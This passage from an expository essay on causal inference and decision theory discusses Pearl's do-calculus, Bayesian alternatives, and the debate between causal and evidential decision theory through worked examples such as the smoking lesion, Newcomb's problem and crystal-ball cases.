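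Pearl and Dawid largely agree about predicting the effects of actions. Both think that this takes more than conditioning on observational data, and they disagree mostly about where to write down the extra assumptions. Dawid's approach is also close to other existing ones. *Potential Outcome and Decision Theoretic Foundations for Statistical Causality* (2023) reformulates it and shows that the result has the same structure as single-world intervention graphs, which represent the outcomes that would follow from setting a variable to a given value.

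### Replacing the rules with Bayes' rule

Lattimore and Rohde (2019), in *Replacing the do-calculus with Bayes rule*, show how to do the whole calculation with ordinary Bayesian statistics. Their model contains past patients, whom nobody intervened on, and a future patient whose treatment somebody will set. Unknown parameters specify each variable's probabilities given its parents, and the past and future patients share all these parameters except the ones for treatment. Applying Bayes' rule to the past patients' records updates beliefs about the parameters, and averaging over those beliefs gives a prediction for the future patient.

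They test the method on 850 invented cases with two treatments, here called A and B, and a third variable, Z:

| Z | Good outcomes with A | Good outcomes with B |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 of 200 (25%) | 180 of 360 (50%) |
| 1 | 200 of 250 (80%) | 36 of 40 (90%) |
| Both | 250 of 450 (56%) | 216 of 400 (54%) |

B does better at each value of Z, but A does slightly better overall. Which treatment is better depends on whether Z influences the choice of treatment, as severity might, or is an effect of the treatment, as later blood pressure might be. The probabilities of a good outcome after intervening are:

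| Assumption | Method | A | B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Z influences treatment | do-calculus | 0.438 | 0.636 |
| Z influences treatment | Bayesian | 0.439 | 0.630 |
| Treatment influences Z | do-calculus | 0.556 | 0.540 |
| Treatment influences Z | Bayesian | 0.555 | 0.539 |

The small differences between the methods come from the Bayesian prior, which in effect adds one imaginary good outcome and one imaginary bad outcome to each group. They would vanish with more data. But the choice between A and B depends on the direction of an arrow, which the data don't determine. A Bayesian who shares every parameter except those for treatment also makes Pearl's assumption that the action replaces only one mechanism.

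*Causal inference with Bayes rule* (2019), a short companion paper, compares this conclusion with one that Dennis Lindley and Melvin Novick reached in 1981. They asked which past cases a new patient is *exchangeable* with, meaning similar enough that the results of those cases apply to the patient. The companion paper adds a step-by-step way to derive such judgements from a causal graph.

The Bayesian method accounts for the uncertainty in small samples, which Pearl's derivations leave out, and it gives an answer even when an effect is not identifiable. In that case, however, the answer can depend entirely on the prior. In the earlier example of a hidden coin, two models that fitted the same observations gave 0.9 and 0.5 for P(Y = 1 | do(X = 1)). Someone who starts out thinking the two models equally likely will predict 0.7, even after a million observations, because every observation is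 equally probable under both models.

Hidden variables also make the calculation harder. In the smoking example, a direct Bayesian approach would have to estimate probabilities for the unobserved genotype, which the data don't determine. Lattimore and Rohde avoid this by rearranging the formula to eliminate the genotype, and they call the result "distinctly *Pearlian*". They know of no practical general method for finding such rearrangements within Bayesian statistics, and suggest adapting Shpitser and Pearl's do-calculus algorithm.

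## Choosing an act by its causal effects

Predictions about actions matter mostly because somebody has to choose one. Pearl (2021), in *Causation and Decision Theory*, gives a rule for choosing. Let U(y) be the utility of an outcome y, a number for how much the agent values it. The agent should choose the x with the highest

EU(x) = the sum over y of P(y | do(x)) × U(y).

EU stands for expected utility, the average utility of the possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. The outcome y covers everything the agent cares about, including anything good or bad about the act itself. An agent who has already observed w would use P(y | do(x), w).

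This is a version of *causal decision theory*, the view that one should choose the act with the best expected causal consequences. *Evidential decision theory* uses P(y | x) in the same formula, so it favours the act one would be most pleased to learn one had performed.

### Acts as evidence

Pearl thinks the evidential formula leads to absurd choices. Patients who followed it would avoid the doctor to reduce their chance of being seriously ill, and people would manipulate barometers to prevent storms.

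Suppose 10 percent of people are seriously ill, and 80 percent of the seriously ill see a doctor, compared with 10 percent of everyone else. Then 47 percent of the people who see a doctor are seriously ill, but only 2 percent of those who stay at home. Staying at home is therefore evidence that a person is not seriously ill. But staying at home has no effect on whether the person is ill, because the causal arrow runs from illness to the visit, so P(ill | do(stay at home)) is still 0.10.

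In another of Pearl's examples, doctors would recommend a drug to men and to women, but not to patients of undisclosed gender. The slides of a talk by Pearl, *Simpson's Paradox, Actions, Decisions, and Free Will*, contain figures for the mirror image of this case:

| Patients | Recovered with the drug | Recovered without it |
|---|---|---|
| Men | 18 of 30 (60%) | 7 of 10 (70%) |
| Women | 2 of 10 (20%) | 9 of 30 (30%) |
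| All | 20 of 40 (50%) | 16 of 40 (40%) |

Gender is a confounder here, as severity was in the hospital's records, so the bottom row wrongly makes the drug look better than no drug. Half the patients are men, so if nothing else confounds the comparison, the probability of recovery is 0.40 under do(drug) and 0.50 under do(no drug). Pearl proves that no such reversal can occur with do() if the action doesn't change the relative sizes of the subgroups. An action that raises the probability of an event in every subgroup then raises it in the whole population.

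Section 4.1 of Pearl's textbook *Causality* explains the mistake by distinguishing an act from an action. An act is behaviour seen from outside. It has causes, such as the person's beliefs and circumstances, and an observer can treat it as evidence of them. An action is an option that somebody is still considering, and its graph omits the arrows from those causes that the graph for an act includes. Pearl states the lesson in verse, saying that evidence an act provides about its motives "should never be used to help one decide" whether to perform it.

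The verse states the rule but gives no argument for it. In the same slides, Pearl calls free will an illusion that a computational model should explain, so he is not claiming that human choices have no causes.

### The smoking lesion

Philosophers usually compare the two rules on a case in which smoking is harmless. The case relies on the same kind of gene as the front-door example, a possibility that the statistician R. A. Fisher raised in the 1950s. Real cigarettes do cause cancer, but suppose that Fisher's hypothesis were the whole truth:

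smoking ← gene → cancer.

The case is known as the smoking lesion because in some versions a lesion replaces the gene. Suppose half the population carries the gene. Among carriers, 80 percent smoke and 50 percent get cancer, and among non-carriers, 20 percent smoke and 10 percent get cancer. Suppose also that the pleasure of smoking adds 10 units of utility and cancer subtracts 100.

| | Cancer risk given the act | Evidential score | Cancer risk under do() | Causal score |
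|---|---|---|---|---|
| Smoke | 0.42 | −32 | 0.30 | −20 |
| Abstain | 0.18 | −18 | 0.30 | −30 |

The evidential formula favours abstaining, because a smoker probably has the gene. Under do(), the risk of cancer is the same whether or not the agent smokes, so an agent who enjoys smoking may as well smoke.

The rules can also disagree in the opposite direction. Stern (2016), in *Counterfactual Reasoning and Practical Reasoning in Causal Graphs*, describes a case in which smoking does cause cancer, but the gene that makes people smoke also protects them, and the two influences cancel exactly. Suppose smoking raises the risk from 0.05 to 0.20 for carriers and from 0.30 to 0.45 for non-carriers, with the other figures as before. Smokers and non-smokers then both have a risk of 0.25. The evidential formula favours smoking, since it is pleasant and doesn't indicate a higher risk. But the risk is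 0.325 under do(smoking) and 0.175 under do(no smoking), so the causal formula favours abstaining, which scores −17.5, over smoking, which scores −22.5.

### Newcomb's problem

The philosopher Robert Nozick published the best-known test case in 1969 and named it after the physicist William Newcomb. An agent sees a transparent box containing $1,000 and an opaque box, and may take the opaque box alone or both. A predictor has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if it predicted the agent would take only that one, and nothing if it predicted the agent would take both.

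Schwarz, in *Intervenionist decision theory without interventions*, draws the graph with the agent's disposition as a common cause of the choice and the prediction:

choice ← disposition → prediction

choice → payoff ← prediction

Suppose the prediction is right with probability 0.99 whichever choice the agent makes, and measure utility in dollars. Conditioning on the choice gives

one box: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

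both boxes: 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000.

The predictor doesn't have to be nearly this good. The evidential formula favours taking one box whenever the accuracy is above 50.05 percent.

The intervention do(choice) cuts the arrow from disposition to choice, so the choice is no longer evidence about the prediction. If p is the probability that the opaque box is full, then

one box: p × $1,000,000

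both boxes: p × $1,000,000 + $1,000.

Taking both boxes is $1,000 better for every value of p. An agent who expects to take both boxes should put p at 0.01 and so expect $10,000 from one box and $11,000 from two. An agent who expects to take one box should put p at 0.99 and so expect $990,000 from one box and $991,000 from two.

One can reach the same conclusion by *dominance*. Taking both boxes is better whether the opaque box is full or empty, so it is better overall. This argument is valid only if the act doesn't affect which state obtains. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* gives the example of a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort whether they are going to pass or fail. The student's argument fails because the graph has an arrow from studying to passing. The two-box argument is valid only if the graph has no arrow from choice to prediction.

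The usual objection is that people who take one box end up richer. Causal decision theorists answer that Newcomb's problem rewards irrational choices, and many add that it would be sensible to train oneself beforehand to take only one box. Pearl's rule can support both this training and taking two boxes when the time comes. In the graph, setting one's disposition before the prediction changes what the predictor does, but setting only one's choice does not. The two pieces of advice are consistent but uncomfortable together, because the training works only if it stops the agent from following the rule when the boxes arrive.

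### Earlier causal decision theories

Causal decision theory is older than Pearl's calculus. Robert Stalnaker suggested in a 1972 letter that an agent should use the probabilities of conditionals, such as "if I took both boxes, the opaque one would be full". Allan Gibbard and William Harper developed this into a theory in 1978. Since taking both boxes has no effect on the contents, the probability of that conditional is p, the same as for the conditional about taking one box.

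Conditionals can be awkward to work with. If nobody tosses a coin, perhaps it is neither true that it would have landed heads nor true that it would have landed tails, in which case the two probabilities may not add up to one. Brian Skyrms avoided conditionals in 1980. His theory separates the factors that an agent can't influence, k, from those that the agent may influence, c. The expected utility of an act a is

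the sum over k of P(k) × [the sum over c of P(c | a, k) × U(a, c, k)].

David Lewis proposed a similar formula in 1981, with *dependency hypotheses* in place of k. Each hypothesis specifies completely how everything the agent cares about does or does not depend on what the agent does now.

Skyrms's formula closely resembles the back-door formula, with k in place of s. If k satisfies the back-door criterion, the formulas give the same answer. In the smoking lesion example, the gene is the only factor needed, and the risk of cancer for someone who smokes is 0.5 × 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.30, as before.

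The graph makes the calculation much smaller. Skyrms's k fully specifies the factors beyond the agent's influence, but the back-door criterion shows that the gene is enough here. When a confounder is unmeasured, the three rules may still give the probabilities, as they did for smoking and tar. A graph also covers acts that nobody considered when drawing it. Pearl (2013) regards this as the main use of causal models in *Actions, Plans, and Direct Effects*, the chapter of *Causality* that contains section 4.1.

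Ellery Eells complained that Gibbard and Harper's theory gives the right answer for the wrong reason. Smoking is the better choice in the lesion case because it affects neither the gene nor cancer. A theory based on conditionals captures this only indirectly, through a suitable account of what makes conditionals true. Stern adds that most people have no opinion about that account but can see that they have no control over their genes. A graph represents the lack of influence directly, as a missing arrow.

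Pearl writes that research on causal inference has settled the debate over which probability belongs in the formula, but that seems too strong. The research has settled how to define and calculate P(y | do(x)). Someone who prefers P(y | x) can accept every theorem of the calculus and still deny that P(y | do(x)) is the right probability to use when choosing an act.

### Small worlds and uncertain graphs

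James Joyce objected that Lewis's theory doesn't apply to the decisions people actually face. Nobody can think about a maximally specific dependency hypothesis, let alone assign it a probability. People deliberate about "small worlds", which include only a few relevant matters.

Stern (2017), in *Interventionist decision theory*, answers the objection by replacing dependency hypotheses with causal hypotheses. A causal hypothesis is a causal graph over a limited set of variables together with objective chances that satisfy the Markov condition. If C(K) is the agent's confidence in hypothesis K, and V(do(a), K) is the value of setting the act to a if K is true, then the expected utility of a is

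the sum over K of C(K) × V(do(a), K).

This gives advice to people who aren't sure what causes what. Suppose an agent has the smoking figures above but doesn't know whether to believe in the gene. On the rival hypothesis there is no gene, and smoking itself raises the risk of cancer from 0.18 to 0.42. The two hypotheses fit the same records of smoking and cancer. If c is the agent's confidence in the rival, then

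smoke: 10 − 100 × [(1 − c) × 0.30 + c × 0.42] = −20 − 12c

abstain: −100 × [(1 − c) × 0.30 + c × 0.18] = −30 + 12c.

Smoking is better only if c is below 5/12, or about 0.42. An agent who merely leans towards Fisher's hypothesis, with c at 0.45, should abstain.

The set of variables can be small, but Stern requires it to include every common cause of any two of its members. He concedes that this may be too demanding. An ideally rational agent would include every variable that might be a common cause and divide their confidence between graphs in which it is one and graphs in which it is not. For real people, this brings back some of the difficulty Joyce complained about.

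It matters that Stern's weights C(K) don't depend on the act. Christopher Meek and Clark Glymour suggested in 1994 that an agent could keep the evidential formula and condition on *intervening* to act. Stern argues that this approach can go wrong, and Schwarz illustrates the argument with numbers. Suppose an agent is evenly divided between two hypotheses. Under the first, the agent has a 0.9 chance of intervening to smoke and a 0.9 chance of cancer. Under the second, both chances are 0.1. Intervening and cancer are independent under each hypothesis.

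Intervening, however, is evidence for the first hypothesis and raises its probability from 0.5 to 0.9. The probability of cancer given the intervention is therefore 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 0.82, although the agent is certain that intervening has no effect on cancer. Stern's weights stay fixed at 0.5, so the probability of cancer is 0.5 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.1 = 0.5, whatever the agent does.

Schwarz then argues that do() is redundant once the weights are fixed. In Newcomb's problem, the opaque box could be certainly full on one causal hypothesis and certainly empty on another. Within each hypothesis, taking both boxes already comes out $1,000 better under ordinary conditioning on the choice. The theory is then more or less Skyrms's and Lewis's, with causal models as the dependency hypotheses.

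This works when the hypotheses are detailed enough to specify the value of every confounder. In the smoking lesion problem, they would have to specify whether this agent has the gene. If a hypothesis includes only the population's chances, conditioning on smoking within that hypothesis gives a cancer risk of 0.42, and the agent still needs do() to get 0.30. So do() allows coarser hypotheses, which is an advantage for anyone who takes Joyce's objection seriously.

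Tung-Ying Wu proposed a structural alternative in 2021. Pearl's equations offer another way to keep the hypotheses small. Given the equations for a few variables, each full set of values for their disturbances determines what would follow from every act on those variables. Such a set can serve as a dependency hypothesis without describing the rest of the world, and the agent can average over the sets, weighting each by its probability.

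### The tickle defence

Evidentialists have a good reply to many of the medical examples. It is that the agent already knows more than the population statistics take into account. Eells argued in 1982 that a gene for smoking would presumably work by giving people a desire to smoke, and that an agent can notice this desire, or "tickle", before choosing:

cancer ← gene → desire → smoking.

Knowing about the desire blocks the path from smoking to cancer. Suppose 80 percent of carriers and 20 percent of non-carriers have the desire, and that nearly everybody acts on it. The desire is already evidence of being a carrier, so someone who feels it has a cancer risk of 0.42 whether or not they go on to smoke. The evidential score is then −32 for smoking and −42 for abstaining, so both theories favour smoking.

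The defence seems especially strong in Pearl's drug example. A doctor who doesn't know a patient's gender can't be prescribing the drug because of it, so the doctor's choice is no evidence of the patient's gender, even though treatment and gender were correlated in the records. An evidentialist doctor would weight the recovery rates for men and women equally and also get 0.40 and 0.50.

A forum post, *Are causal decision theorists trying to outsmart conditional probabilities?*, proposes a test of what people believe in such cases. Someone who claims that, given everything they know, visiting the doctor makes it more likely that they are ill should be willing, once in the waiting room, to bet on being ill at odds that match the higher probability. Many people would probably refuse, which suggests that they never accepted the conditional probability as their own. The post also suggests that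 in every practically relevant version of the example, the correlation disappears once the agent takes all their evidence into account.

Arif Ahmed defends a similar position in the book *Evidence, Decision and Causality*, where he argues that the two theories recommend the same act in realistic cases of this kind. If he is right, the examples of the doctor and the smoker count against a careless use of statistics rather than against evidential decision theory.

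The tickle defence assumes that agents can detect how the common cause influences their choice. A gene might influence the choice without anyone noticing, for instance by making certain arguments for smoking seem more convincing. Smoking would then still be bad news, even for an agent who knew all their own desires. The defence also doesn't remove the disagreement over Newcomb's problem if the predictor can foresee the choice better than the agent could from knowing their own desires. Many evidentialists don't want that disagreement removed, because they think taking one box is correct.

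Ahmed also has examples on the other side. Kment, in *Decision, Causality, and Pre-Determination*, thinks that Newcomb cases support causal decision theory but that Ahmed's examples support the evidential theory, so a new account is needed. In Ahmed's "Betting on the Past", the agent must take one of two bets on whether the distant past determined that they would now take the second bet:

| | The past determined the second bet | It did not |
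|---|---|---|
| Take the first bet | win $10 | lose $1 |
| Take the second bet | win $1 | lose $10 |

The agent can't affect the past, and the first bet is $9 better in both columns, so Pearl's rule favours it. But if the past determines everything, anyone who takes the first bet is certain to lose $1, and anyone who takes the second is certain to win $1. Here the correlation between the bet and the past holds without exception, and it doesn't depend on a desire the agent might notice.

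### When it is best to do nothing

Vassend (2022), in *Sometimes It Is Better to Do Nothing*, tries to break the deadlock with an everyday case that has no hidden common cause of the act and the outcome. A computer works most of the time but sometimes freezes. Its owner knows nothing about computers and there is no repair shop nearby, so the best choice is to leave it alone. Vassend thinks the owner reasons from two claims:

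1. Leaving the computer alone doesn't change the probability that it will work.
2. Trying to repair it lowers that probability.

Pearl's formal example is a system with the arrows U → X, U → E and X → E. The system works (E = 1) exactly when U and X have the same value. Suppose U is 0 or 1 with equal probability, and X matches U 90 percent of the time. Without intervention, the system works with probability 0.9. Setting X to either value makes it independent of U, so the probability falls to 0.5.

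The example shows that Pearl's rule needs a small addition. Comparing do(X = 0) with do(X = 1) gives a tie, but the best option is to leave X to its usual causes, which is the "idle" setting of the regime variable. The agent has to consider this option too, using the original probabilities P(y) to calculate its expected utility. With this option included, both of Vassend's claims are true and lead to the right choice.

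He argues that the two claims can't both hold in evidential decision theory, which uses a single probability distribution. In that distribution, the overall probability of E is a weighted average of its probabilities given each act. If the probability that the owner interferes is 20 percent, the overall probability that the system will work is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.82. Leaving it alone then raises the probability to 0.9, contrary to the first claim. A weighted average is always less than the highest value being averaged if any lower value has weight.

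Vassend says the proof doesn't require agents to assign probabilities to their own acts, only that some assignment be consistent with their other beliefs. But the proof also requires that this assignment give interfering a probability above zero. If the probability is zero, the overall probability is 0.9 and both claims hold. A probability above zero is a fair assumption about somebody who is still deciding, but it brings back the probabilities for acts that Vassend hoped to avoid.

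The evidentialist can also give up the first claim and still leave the computer alone, because 0.9 is higher than 0.5. Vassend replies that this has a drawback. If a computer has frozen about once every three weeks, its owner would naturally put the probability of a week without trouble at about 2/3. But on the evidential theory, the owner can't adopt this figure as the overall probability without first considering how likely they are to tamper with the machine.

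That drawback seems small. The computer's record comes from weeks when nobody tampered with it, so 2/3 is a natural estimate of the probability of a trouble-free week *given* that the owner leaves it alone. An evidentialist can compare this estimate with the lower probability given an attempted repair and make the right choice.

Vassend argues more convincingly that evidentialists must say which ways of arriving at a conditional probability count as evidential. An evidentialist could add Pearl's regime variable to the graph and condition on its value, which would reproduce every result of do(). But if any causal reasoning is allowed in constructing the probabilities, an evidentialist could equally set P(cancer | smoking) to the value of P(cancer | do(smoking)), and the two theories would no longer differ. The owner uses the computer's record because leaving the computer alone keeps the same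 mechanisms at work, and that is a causal judgement even if the final calculation contains no do().

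## Whether an agent's own choice is an intervention

Pearl's rule treats the agent's own act as do(x), which cuts the act off from its usual causes. An experimenter who assigns treatments by coin toss does cut those connections. But people who decide to smoke, or to take both of Newcomb's boxes, decide for reasons, and the causes of those reasons may be in the graph.

Glymour and Meek, in *Conditioning and Intervening*, argued in 1994 that much of the dispute between causal and evidential decision theorists comes down to this question. They distinguish conditioning on an event from conditioning on an action that brings the event about. Both camps could use the evidential formula, known as *conditional expected utility*, and disagree only about what the options are. The argument for taking both of Newcomb's boxes then runs as follows:

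1. An agent should choose the option with the highest conditional expected utility.
2. In a genuine choice, each option is an intervention. It has no causes in the graph, and it affects other things only through the act.
3. By the Markov condition, an intervention is independent of everything it doesn't affect.
4. The choice doesn't affect the prediction.
5. The opaque box is therefore equally likely to be full whichever option the agent takes, and taking both boxes is worth $1,000 more.

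On this view an evidentialist who takes one box can accept every premise except the second.

In *The Chances of Choices*, Stern notes that the second premise is hard to believe in Newcomb's problem. The predictor has a good record with people who made the same choice, and the agent has no reason to expect to be an exception. A defender of two-boxing can reply that an agent who isn't intervening isn't really choosing. On this view, standards of rational choice apply only to real choices, so the agent should ignore the possibility of not intervening, however likely it is.

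### Robots and muscle twitches

Schwarz objects that the second premise requires a freedom that many agents lack. A predictor might make mistakes because the agent's disposition doesn't fully determine the choice, in which case something else influences the choice and might count as an intervention. But the disposition might fully determine the choice while the predictor sees only imperfect signs of it. Then nothing outside the graph influences the choice, so no intervention is possible. A robot's program may determine its choices in this way. The robot still has to choose, and many people study decision theory because they want to build such robots.

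Pearl's own definition avoids this problem, because do(x) is well defined even if nobody could carry it out. But P(y | do(x)) is then no longer an ordinary conditional probability. Stern observes that Glymour and Meek face the same difficulty, because they treat "no intervention" as actual and all interventions as hypothetical. The agent then asks what would be likely under a hypothetical act, rather than what is likely given the actual one. That abandons the first premise, which was supposed to be common ground.

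Schwarz also objects that the definition of an intervention is too broad. Suppose random electrical fluctuations in people's muscles sometimes make them take one box, whatever their disposition. The fluctuations fit the technical definition, since they influence the act and are independent of its other causes. But nobody controls them, so the agent has no reason to care how well people do when one occurs. One could require the intervention to be the agent's own decision. That excludes the fluctuations but makes the robot's case worse, because the decision must then have no causes in the graph.

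Schwarz had hoped to avoid interventions by using two causal hypotheses, one in which the opaque box is certainly full and another in which it is certainly empty. In *IDT again*, Schwarz withdraws this suggestion after a conversation with Stern. Causal models usually have to be *minimal*, meaning that removing any arrow would violate the Markov condition. If the box is certain to be full, its contents are independent of the prediction, so the arrow between them is superfluous. An agent who knows the predictor's accuracy is then left with a single causal hypothesis. Ordinary conditioning within that hypothesis favours taking one box, and the agent can hardly regard the decision as an outside influence that the predictor failed to foresee. Schwarz comes to doubt that causal models are much use in decision theory.

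That conclusion seems too pessimistic. Minimality is a condition on graphs and probabilities, but Pearl's models also contain equations. The equation that connects the prediction to the contents of the box still holds when the prediction is certain. An agent can therefore use these equations to describe what depends on what, but then needs do() to work out the result of an act that the equations rule out.

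### Being unsure whether one is intervening

Stern argued in 2019 that agents should sometimes be certain that they are intervening and sometimes certain that they are not. In his example of an agent who should be certain she is intervening, Moriah uses yellow dye to give herself yellowish skin for a zombie costume. Iron deficiency causes both yellowish skin and fatigue, but her reason for using the dye has nothing to do with iron, so using it isn't evidence of future fatigue. In his example of an agent who should be certain of not intervening, a Newcomb predictor errs only when the air pressure fluctuates heavily. The agent doesn't control the air pressure, so deciding can't make the agent an exception to the predictor's record. Stern thinks this agent should take one box.

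Often an agent will be unsure. The obvious approach is to average the causal and evidential scores. Let r be the agent's probability of intervening and p the probability that the opaque box is full if the agent intervenes. With a predictor who is right 99 percent of the time, the scores are

one box: r × $1,000,000p + (1 − r) × $990,000

both boxes: r × ($1,000,000p + $1,000) + (1 − r) × $11,000.

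The terms with p are the same in both lines, so taking both boxes is better only if r × $1,000 is more than (1 − r) × $979,000, which requires r to be above 979/980, or about 0.999. Even a small doubt about whether one is intervening favours one box, because the possible gain from taking both is small compared with the possible loss.

The average can also count the same exceptions twice. In another of Stern's cases, ten people in every hundred have a special freedom that they don't know about. The predictor is right about the other ninety and about half of the ten, which makes 95 percent overall. An agent with no further information should set r to 0.1 and use an accuracy of 100 percent in the (1 − r) terms, because the 95 percent already includes the ten. Taking one box then has an expected advantage of 0.9 × $999,000 − 0.1 × $1,000 = $899,000. An evidentialist who used the overall accuracy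 would get the same result, $950,000 − $51,000. So averaging adds nothing if the predictor's record already includes people who intervene and the choice is no sign of being one of them.

Stern rejects the simple average for another reason, which is that an agent can fail to intervene in more than one way. Suppose children who are weirdly obsessed with Halloween tend to have yellowish skin and also tend to get ostracised at school:

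fatigue ← iron deficiency → yellowish skin ← obsession → ostracism

Moriah is sure that her decision doesn't come from iron deficiency, but it might come from an obsession she hasn't noticed. Suppose she is 50 percent confident that she is intervening, and that 10 percent of all children and 60 percent of those with yellowish skin are iron deficient. Weighting these two rates by her confidence gives her a probability of iron deficiency of 0.5 × 0.1 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.35 if she uses the dye. That is a mistake, since she knows that using the dye is not evidence about her iron.

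Stern instead puts the agent's intention in the graph as a separate variable. The agent assigns a probability to each hypothesis about what causes the intention, works out the value of intending the act under each, and averages the results. Moriah considers graphs in which obsession causes her intention and graphs in which nothing causes it, but none in which iron deficiency causes it. Her decision can therefore be evidence that she will be ostracised, but not that she will be tired.

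When an act has only one suspected common cause with the outcome, this method gives the same answer as the simple average. In the smoking lesion example, smoking and abstaining scored −20 and −30 under do(), and −32 and −18 evidentially, so smoking is the better choice only if r is above 7/12 (about 0.58). Stern accepts this consequence, although most philosophers, including many evidentialists, think it obvious that the agent should smoke.

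He thinks their intuition is less reliable than it looks, because they react differently to a case with a similar structure. In Andy Egan's 2007 example, an agent can press a button that kills all psychopaths. The agent would like a world without psychopaths but doesn't want to die, and believes that only a psychopath would press the button. Most people say the agent shouldn't press it. In a milder version, suppose the agent has a 0.01 probability of being a psychopath, which rises to 0.95 given that they press the button. Pressing is worth 10 if they are not a psychopath and −100 if they are, and not pressing is worth 0. The expected value of pressing is 8.9 under do() and −94.5 under conditioning, so pressing is the better choice only if r is above 0.91.

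Stern suggests that people assume by default that they are intervening. In the button case, the probability of being a psychopath matters even on that assumption, so they start to wonder what the decision reveals about them. In the smoking case, an intervening agent should smoke whether or not they have the gene, so people never wonder what the decision reveals.

Stern uses an argument by the philosopher Michael Dummett to answer a possible objection, that an agent who can't intervene has no decision to make. If I don't know what I will do, and I know that I will do whatever I decide, I still have to make up my mind, even if I believe that somebody has already predicted the result. This seems right, and it counts against the attempt to save the second premise by ignoring choices that aren't interventions.

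### The chances of an agent's options

Even an agent who is certain of intervening may not be able to use the third premise. The Markov condition applies to the objective chances in a causal model. If an agent is unsure of those chances, one independent event may be evidence about another, as in Schwarz's example with a cancer probability of 0.82.

Stern gives a simpler example with two weather forecasters. One puts the chance of rain in New Orleans and the chance of bad air in Shanghai at 0.8 each, and the other puts both at 0.4. Both treat the two events as independent. Someone who trusts the forecasters equally starts with a probability of 0.6 for bad air in Shanghai. If it then rains in New Orleans, the first forecaster becomes twice as credible as the second, and the probability of bad air rises to 2/3 × 0.8 + 1/3 × 0.4, or about 0.67. The rain has no causal connection with the air in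 Shanghai, but it is evidence about which forecaster is right.

To stop an intervention from being evidence of this kind, Stern requires every causal hypothesis to give it the same chance, c. Write wi for the agent's confidence in hypothesis i, and Pi(y) for the chance of y according to that hypothesis. Since the intervention and y are independent within each hypothesis,

P(intervention | y) = the sum over i of wi × c × Pi(y), divided by the sum over i of wi × Pi(y), which equals c.

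Learning y leaves the probability of the intervention at c, so y and the intervention are independent in the agent's beliefs too. If the chance of the intervention had been 0.5 under both hypotheses in Schwarz's example, the probability of cancer would have stayed at 0.5.

Stern considers two principles about genuine choice that would have this effect:

- **Chance Transparency:** the agent is certain of the chance of choosing each option.
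- **Chance Indifference:** every option has the same chance, so the chances don't incline the agent towards any of them.

Transparency has some appeal if people know what they are about to do without observing themselves, as some philosophers of action hold. But someone who has lit a cigarette after every meal for twenty years may not know the exact chance of lighting the next one. Indifference is harder to believe, because upbringing, genes and personality make some options far more likely than others. It also makes the probabilities depend on how the options are counted. A smoker would have a 1/2 chance of abstaining if the options were smoking and abstaining, but only a 1/3 chance if they were two brands and abstaining.

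In *Correlation, Causation, and Choice*, Stern doesn't insist on either principle. He says that if they are too demanding for real agents, that may begin a new argument against causal decision theory. The argument would affect only versions of the theory that keep the first premise. Stern's earlier theory yields causal advice without any such principle, at least when the agent has no foreknowledge, because its weights for the hypotheses don't depend on the act.

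Huber reaches Glymour and Meek's position from the principle of total evidence. An agent's evidence often includes the fact that the agent alone brought about the act, by a hard intervention. Causal decision theory is then evidential decision theory with all the evidence included. A practical advantage is that expected utility doesn't depend on how one divides up the possible states of the world, whereas in Savage's and Lewis's theories it does.

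The qualifier "often" matters in Newcomb's problem. The agent knows, "I am bringing this about," but so did the people in the predictor's record, and the predictor foresaw their choices anyway. The agent's total evidence favours taking both boxes only if it includes the information that this decision, unlike theirs, is independent of whatever the predictor relied on.

### Crystal balls and time machines

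Agents might also have evidence about the results of their choices before they choose. Philosophers call such choices *exotic*. In an example from Stern, in *An Interventionist’s Guide to Exotic Choice*, an oracle tells someone who would enjoy smoking that their lungs will blacken, and that smoking causes cancer only by blackening the lungs:

smoking → black lungs → cancer

Hitchcock (2015), in *Conditioning, intervening, and decision*, extended Glymour and Meek's approach to cover cases of crystal balls and time travel. As Stern describes the method, the agent first models the intervention and then conditions on the foreseen result, which amounts to using P(cancer | do(smoke), black lungs). Conditioning on black lungs blocks the only path from smoking to cancer, so the risk is the same whether or not the agent smokes, and they may as well smoke.

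The order of modelling the intervention and conditioning on the evidence matters. Egan imagines an agent with a time machine who can send fire engines to the Library of Alexandria or go back and steal one book before it burns. Suppose the fire engines would save every book with probability 0.5, and the theft would succeed with probability 0.9. The agent knows from historical records that the library burned down. If the agent models the intervention first and then conditions on the records, every case in which the fire engines succeed is excluded, so the agent should steal the book. If the agent conditions first, using a model in which nobody travels back, the agent learns only that the library burns when nobody interferes, and the fire engines still seem to have an even chance of saving every book.

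Hitchcock's method goes wrong, at least by the standards of causal decision theory, when the foreseen result is a collider. Stern credits Nevin Climenhaga with the following example. A burglar will pick one of 1,000 houses at random tonight, break down its door if necessary, and steal everything he can. A crystal ball shows you your own front door lying broken tomorrow morning. You could also kick the door down yourself, which would hurt a little:

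kick → broken door ← burglary

Suppose only you or the burglar could have broken the door. If you don't kick it, the burglar must have broken it, and you are certain to lose your possessions. If you do kick it, the broken door is no longer evidence of a burglary, and the risk is 1 in 1,000. If the kick has a value of −1 and a burglary −100, the expected value is −1.1 for kicking and −100 for not kicking. But kicking the door doesn't change the chance of a burglary, because the burglar picks a house by rolling a die.

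Pearl's own rule gives the same strange advice, because under it an agent who has observed w should use P(y | do(x), w). Conditioning on w is harmless when w is ordinary evidence about the past. But when w is a collider that the act affects, observing it opens a path that cutting the arrows into the act can't block.

Stern proposes treating the foreseen result as an intervention too. You suppose that something unconnected with you or the burglar will break the door. The risk of burglary is then 1 in 1,000 whatever you do. Kicking scores −1.1 and not kicking scores −0.1, so not kicking is the better choice. In the black lungs case, this method gives the same answer as Hitchcock's.

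But you have no reason to believe in this third cause, since the crystal ball showed a broken door and not how it broke. Stern agrees that it would be irrational to believe that something else will break the door, but says that you suppose it only in order to decide. He argues that a genuine choice must be independent of whatever the agent takes to be settled, which with a crystal ball includes part of the future. Frank Ramsey wrote something similar about the past in 1929. He thought that our present decisions cannot, for us, be evidence about it.

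Chance Indifference would explain why genuine choice requires this independence. Suppose you had an even chance of kicking the door before you looked into the crystal ball. Once you have seen the broken door, the chance that you will kick it is 0.5 / (0.5 + 0.5 × 0.001), or about 0.999. Because this is so close to 1, Chance Indifference implies that you no longer have a genuine choice. Treating the broken door as an intervention keeps the chance at 0.5. But this explanation depends on Chance Indifference, and a causal decision theorist who rejects that principle needs another reason to set aside part of what the agent believes.

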